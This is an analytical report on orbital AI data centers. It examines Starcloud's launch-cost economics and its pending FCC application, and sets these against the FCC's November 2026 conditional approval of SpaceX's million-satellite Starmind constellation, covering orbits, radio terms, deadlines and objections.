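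Starcloud may be roughly right about the launch price it needs, if it can build a 200-kilowatt satellite that weighs three tons, but that will be hard. An ordinary rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips weighs about 1.4 tons and draws 120 kilowatts, so 200 kilowatts of them would weigh about 2.3 tons, leaving only 700 kg for the solar array, radiators, propulsion and everything else. Starcloud will have to strip the racks down, as Nvidia is trying to do for SpaceX's Kyber Galaxy, and build lighter radiators than anyone has flown.

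These are the main launch prices in the debate:

| Price per kilogram | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| More than $6,500 | What Starcloud was to pay for its first two prototypes |
| About $3,000 | A full Falcon 9, at $74 million for 25 tons |
| About $1,500 | Forethought's figure for launches today |
| About $500 | Starcloud's target for Starcloud-3 |
| $200 | The level Google's Suncatcher team says it needs |
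| About $100 | Rough parity in Forethought's model |
| $50 | The assumption in the founders' 2024 white paper |

At a launch price of $1,500 per kilogram, a gigawatt of Starcloud's light satellites would cost about $53 billion, 40 percent more than a data center on the grid. With satellites as heavy as Forethought's, a gigawatt would cost about $95 billion.

Forethought considers Starcloud's published cost estimates "overly optimistic" but says the company may have engineering ideas it has not revealed. Forethought's most pessimistic case assumes launches at $250 per kilogram and radiators no better than those on the International Space Station. These assumptions add more than $8 billion per gigawatt and bring the total to over $56 billion, about 50 percent more than on the ground. A satellite executive who could not book a Falcon 9 told Reuters that nothing in the industry suggests launch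 prices will drop.

Even if the price falls far enough, Starcloud has to finance the satellites. In Forethought's middle scenario, everything except the computing hardware costs $9.4 billion per gigawatt, or $188 billion for 20 gigawatts. At that rate, the $450 million Starcloud has raised would pay for about 240 satellites if it spent the money on nothing else and its customers bought all the chips. It will need to borrow or raise much more long before the system is complete, and the letters of interest it described to the FCC are unlikely to persuade lenders by themselves.

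### How much electricity AI needs

Starcloud's full 20-gigawatt system would use 175 terawatt-hours a year if it ran continuously. The world's data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). O'Callaghan reported 415 terawatt-hours for 2024. The system would equal more than a third of the 2025 total, or about two and a half years of growth at the 2024 to 2025 rate. This would be a large contribution, but AI would still need electricity from the grid.

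Starcloud is right that new data centers wait a long time for power. The wait for a grid connection is up to five years in many parts of the United States, according to Forethought. Space Daily's *In parts of Britain and North America, securing the power* (2026) gives five to 15 years for some places. Local opposition had also blocked or delayed more than $98 billion of US projects by mid-2025, by one estimate that Forethought cites. In a Gallup poll, about 71 percent of Americans opposed building a data center near them.

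A company that cannot get a grid connection can instead generate its own electricity on the ground, as Musk's AI company xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis, where it opened a data center in 122 days. In Forethought's model, the cheapest data center with its own power supply costs $36.8 billion per gigawatt, slightly less than one using the grid. Gas turbines have waiting lists of several years and pollute the air around them. Even so, orbital data centers have to beat this option on cost or speed, not only the wait for a grid connection.

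Orbital data centers are unlikely to come online sooner than those on the ground this decade. A developer who joined a five-year queue for grid power at the end of 2026 would get power at the end of 2031. In the slower of Forethought's two scenarios, Starship becomes rapidly reusable in mid-2030 and makes about 1,095 flights in 2031, enough for about four gigawatts of computing across all companies. The faster scenario has up to 100 gigawatts in orbit by the end of 2030, but it assumes rapid reuse by 2027 and more than 10,000 flights in a single year.

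## November 2026: the FCC approves SpaceX's million satellites while Starcloud waits

On 25 November 2026 the FCC gave SpaceX permission to launch and operate up to one million data-center satellites, a system the company calls Starmind. The order, DA 26-1273, granted part of SpaceX's application with conditions and deferred another part. The FCC describes it as the first US authorization of this kind, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026).

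SpaceX had filed its application on 30 January. The FCC accepted it on 4 February, which is also the date on Starcloud's own application. In its notice, the FCC quoted SpaceX's description of the system as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use all of the Sun's power. The formal comment period ended on 23 March, but the dispute continued by letter. The Center for Space Environmentalism was still replying to SpaceX on 22 September, in its *Response to the SpaceX Ex Parte communication* (2026).

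### Permitted orbits and radio use

SpaceX originally asked for altitudes from 500 to 2,000 km, and the FCC approved 500 to 1,002 km. Within that range, SpaceX may use six combinations of altitude and inclination, according to *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*. The company had probably dropped the higher altitudes before the decision, since Boley and colleagues also give 1,002 km as the top of its planned sun-synchronous orbits. Szondy (2026) reports in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* that the satellites would be 70 to 75 meters across.

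SpaceX's satellites, like Starcloud's, would exchange data by laser. SpaceX may use radio only for backup and emergency control, in the same two Ka-band ranges that Starcloud has requested.

CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* describes several terms the FCC attached to this radio link. SpaceX must coordinate with present and future operators of fixed-satellite services, which connect satellites with antennas at fixed places on the ground. SpaceX has no protection from their signals. If its own transmissions cause documented harmful interference, it must immediately stop transmitting until it has solved the problem.

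Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) describes a broader permission, reporting that SpaceX may also use radio to supplement the links between satellites. This is hard to reconcile with CircleID and EconoTimes, which both report that SpaceX may use the radio only for backup and emergency control.

### Deadlines without a bond

SpaceX has to meet four deployment milestones. The last column of the table shows how fast it would have to add satellites if it only just met each one.

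| Deadline | Satellites required | Average pace since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 | |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 | 137 a day |
| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 | 365 a day |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 684 a day |

These rates exclude replacements for satellites that fail or wear out. SpaceX had more than 11,000 satellites in orbit at the time of the decision, Newsweek reports, so meeting the 2035 deadline alone would take about nine times that number. The company says its goal would take thousands of launches a year, while regulators have so far cleared about 145 a year for Starship, according to Canales (2026), in *Starmind*. Canales expects "a pilot fleet at most". Canales used to work at Viasat, which opposed the application, but that doesn't change the large gap between the two launch figures.

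SpaceX does not have to build a million satellites. Neenan (2026), in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*, reports that SpaceX must complete the constellation by November 2040, while Newsweek writes that the authorization does not specify whether it has to launch them all. The two accounts are compatible because an operator that misses a milestone normally loses authorization only for the satellites it has not launched.

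Canales reports that the FCC did not require a surety bond from SpaceX. At the old maximum, a bond would have come to only $5 per satellite. The FCC also approved SpaceX's application without a processing round.

The license runs for 15 years from the day SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works. If SpaceX waited until the first deadline to launch one, it would hold the license until November 2048, 22 years after the FCC granted it.

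### How the FCC dealt with the objections

Amazon Leo, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society all opposed the application. EconoTimes lists orbital debris, collisions and harm to astronomy among their concerns.

The FCC deferred SpaceX's request for an exemption that would let it dispose of certain satellites without burning them up in the atmosphere, CircleID reports. The usual alternatives are to move a satellite to a higher, less crowded orbit or to send it away from the Earth.

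SpaceX must also report to the FCC every 1 January and 1 July. According to Newsweek, the reports must include how many satellites it has launched, how many communicated with the Earth and how many it has taken out of service. The Secure World Foundation wanted the FCC to make each expansion of Starcloud's constellation depend on how well the first satellites perform. CircleID, EconoTimes and Newsweek describe no such condition for SpaceX. In May, SpaceX had offered to begin below 600 km, but the approved range extends about 400 km higher.

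The FCC rejected the environmental and astronomical objections, saying that such effects are outside its jurisdiction, and approved the system without an environmental review. It therefore did not have to find that the satellites would be harmless. This makes the ruling difficult to overcome with better science, because a study showing that the satellites would be brighter than expected, or would release more metal into the stratosphere, would not give the FCC powers it believes it lacks.

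The ruling is less convincing for radio astronomy. The FCC's main job in licensing satellites is to manage interference between users of the radio spectrum, including radio telescopes. If Starcloud's computers leaked radio noise into a band that astronomers use, the FCC could hardly treat that as someone else's responsibility.

On the day of the decision, the American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed". It expects the satellites to undermine decades of federal spending on telescopes and spoil the public's view of the night sky. The society argues that the FCC has to consider optical and infrared astronomy because no other licensing agency can. The lack of another agency doesn't give the FCC that authority, though it is a good reason for Congress to assign the task to someone. The society could put more emphasis on the FCC's statement in April that efforts to reduce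 light pollution are a factor in the public interest.

### Can the opponents still challenge the approval?

FCC staff issued the order on behalf of the agency's commissioners, as shown by the "DA" in its number, which stands for "delegated authority". Opponents therefore have to ask the commissioners to review the order before they can go to court. They have 30 days to do so, but the thirtieth day is Christmas, so the deadline moves to Monday 28 December. SpaceX can go ahead in the meantime, because a request for review does not automatically suspend a license.

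One accepted ground for review is that staff decided a question of law or policy the commissioners had not yet resolved. The order is open to that objection because the FCC itself calls it the first of its kind. But FCC Chairman Brendan Carr celebrated the approval, so opponents probably have a better chance in court afterwards. EconoTimes mentioned no request for review in its report the day after the decision.

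A successful challenge would also affect Starcloud, because if a court required the FCC to consider the environmental effects of SpaceX's million satellites, the agency would find it hard to ignore the effects of Starcloud's 88,000.

### The two applications compared

| | SpaceX | Starcloud |
|---|---|---|
| Number of satellites | Up to 1,000,000 | Up to 88,000 |
| Altitudes requested | 500–2,000 km | 600–850 km |
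| Altitudes approved | 500–1,002 km | No decision yet |
| Orbits | Sun-synchronous, and others at about 30 degrees | Sun-synchronous, crossing the equator at about 6 a.m. |
| Backup radio | 18.8–19.3 and 28.6–29.1 GHz, unprotected | The same |
| Deadlines | First satellite by 2033, all by 2040 | Asks for none |
| Surety bond | None | Asks for none |
| Processing round | None | Asks for none |
| Disposal | Exemption from re-entry for some satellites deferred | Re-entry for all satellites |
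| Size of each satellite | 70–75 m across | Possibly 1,320 m² in area |
| Satellites in orbit now | More than 11,000, for other purposes | One |

Both companies left out technical details when they applied. They differ most in experience. SpaceX has operated thousands of satellites at once, moved them out of each other's way and brought old ones down. Starcloud has tested an AI chip in orbit, which provides useful evidence about its computers but hardly any about its ability to run a constellation.

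### Which of the FCC's reasons apply to Starcloud

The FCC is still reviewing the other applicants' proposals and intends to decide on them under its regular procedures, EconoTimes reports. When Carr announced the approval on X, he wrote that Starmind and "competitor constellations" would extend the US lead in AI, but he did not name Starcloud or promise anyone a license. Any more specific claim about Starcloud's chances is an inference from the SpaceX decision.

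Starcloud can rely on that decision most safely for its radio link. It wants the same frequencies as SpaceX for the same purpose and has offered to accept the same lack of protection from interference. Since *Melody Music v. FCC*, a 1965 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, the FCC has had to explain why it treats similar applicants differently. The agency would struggle to justify refusing Starcloud a backup link that it has allowed for a system eleven times as large.

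The same terms would be riskier for Starcloud, though, because SpaceX can send commands over its own laser network, while Starcloud would rely on another company's. If a Starcloud satellite lost its connection to that network while Starcloud was under orders to keep its radio silent, Starcloud could not command the satellite.

The bond and the processing round should cause Starcloud no difficulty either, but it will probably have to accept deadlines like SpaceX's.

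The ruling on jurisdiction is the part of the SpaceX decision that helps Starcloud most. The limits of the FCC's authority do not depend on who is applying, so the agency will presumably give astronomers the same answer it gave in the SpaceX case about reflected light, infrared radiation and satellites burning up in the atmosphere. The American Astronomical Society would then have only its arguments about radio noise and debris.

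The FCC also justified its approval by saying that SpaceX's project could attract investment and support US leadership in AI, much as SpaceX had argued in March. Starcloud can make the same case on a smaller scale and add that a second supplier would give customers a choice. But the US benefits only if someone builds the satellites. SpaceX has its own rockets and a satellite business, while Starcloud has $450 million and would have to buy most of its launches from SpaceX.

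SpaceX's approval helps Starcloud least on debris. After allowing a million satellites, the FCC can hardly object to 88,000 on number alone, but the risk of collisions depends on satellite design, operator skill and the traffic already in the same orbits. Starcloud has not named its coolant, explained how it would arrange its satellites or finished its debris assessment. SpaceX's answers cannot replace Starcloud's, and the approval adds to the traffic Starcloud has to plan for.

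A partial grant, which is common for large systems, therefore seems more likely than a refusal. The FCC could approve the radio link and a first group of satellites at the lowest altitudes, and defer the rest until Starcloud supplies the missing analysis.

### Two companies in the same orbits

Starcloud's whole altitude range, 600 to 850 km, lies within the range the FCC has approved for SpaceX. The two companies' satellites would share altitudes only where SpaceX's six permitted shells overlap Starcloud's range. Some overlap is very likely because SpaceX's planned sun-synchronous orbits begin at 565 km, but there may be gaps between the shells.

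Starcloud could in principle fit into such a gap. If it had 50 km of altitude to itself and flew its rings 1 km apart, each of the 50 rings would hold 1,760 satellites. The satellites in a ring would be about 25 km apart, instead of the 127 km possible with Starcloud's full altitude range. A satellite in orbit covers 25 km in just over three seconds, so Starcloud would have to control its satellites' positions much more precisely.

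SpaceX's license does not entitle it to keep Starcloud out. The Outer Space Treaty bars countries from claiming any part of space, so the FCC cannot make a company the owner of an orbit. A satellite operator's legal priority normally comes from its radio license, but SpaceX's license gives it no priority.

Being licensed first still gives SpaceX practical advantages. Starcloud's debris report named no other users of its orbits, but Starcloud can't leave out SpaceX's system now that the FCC has approved it. SpaceX didn't have to account for Starcloud's satellites in its own application because it filed first.

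Starcloud could still be the first to occupy some of these altitudes. About 400,000 of SpaceX's million satellites would fly in orbits that are not sun-synchronous. If satellites in any shell count toward its milestones, SpaceX could meet the 2035 deadline without launching any into the orbits Starcloud wants. Published accounts of the order include no separate deadline for SpaceX to use those orbits or give them up.

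Suppose Starcloud had filled a ring at 700 km before SpaceX was ready to launch to the same altitude. Neither company could exclude the other, whether by having the earlier license or by arriving first. They would need to agree on separate altitudes, or at least on flying in the same direction.

Starcloud would enter those talks in a weak position because it has promised to move its own satellites whenever another operator does not cooperate, and because it needs SpaceX's rockets and lasers. The FCC could help by requiring both companies to agree on a traffic plan before either launches large numbers of satellites into a shared shell. It already requires SpaceX to coordinate its radio use with operators that arrive later, and the same principle would make sense for orbits.

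### Other applicants

Three more US companies have asked the FCC to approve orbital data centers. Orbital wants 100,000 satellites, Blue Origin 51,600 and Cowboy Space 20,000. Together with SpaceX and Starcloud, they have applied for about 1.26 million satellites, 7 percent of them Starcloud's.

Starcloud's altitude range falls entirely within Blue Origin's, and its upper part overlaps Cowboy Space's. The Center for Space Environmentalism has commented on Orbital's application and replied to Cowboy Space's response to critics, so both of those proposals have already drawn formal objections.

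The FCC is deciding on these systems separately, so each approval leaves the next applicant with more satellites to plan around. DarkSky and its partners asked for a joint study partly to avoid this problem. The study would let the FCC compare ways of sharing the orbits before committing to one company's plan, but it would delay every applicant, including those with small systems.

### The status of Starcloud's application

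By the evening of 25 November 2026, the FCC had approved only SpaceX's system. Starcloud's application remained pending the next day, when EconoTimes reported that the FCC was still reviewing the other proposals.

The FCC has not announced when it will decide on Starcloud's application. It decided on SpaceX's 294 days after accepting it for filing. The same interval for Starcloud would end on 1 January 2027, but one earlier case is too little to base a forecast on. The FCC can now reuse much of its reasoning about radio and jurisdiction from the SpaceX decision, which should save time. Any further questions about Starcloud's satellites, or about how they would share their orbits with SpaceX's, would take longer to settle.
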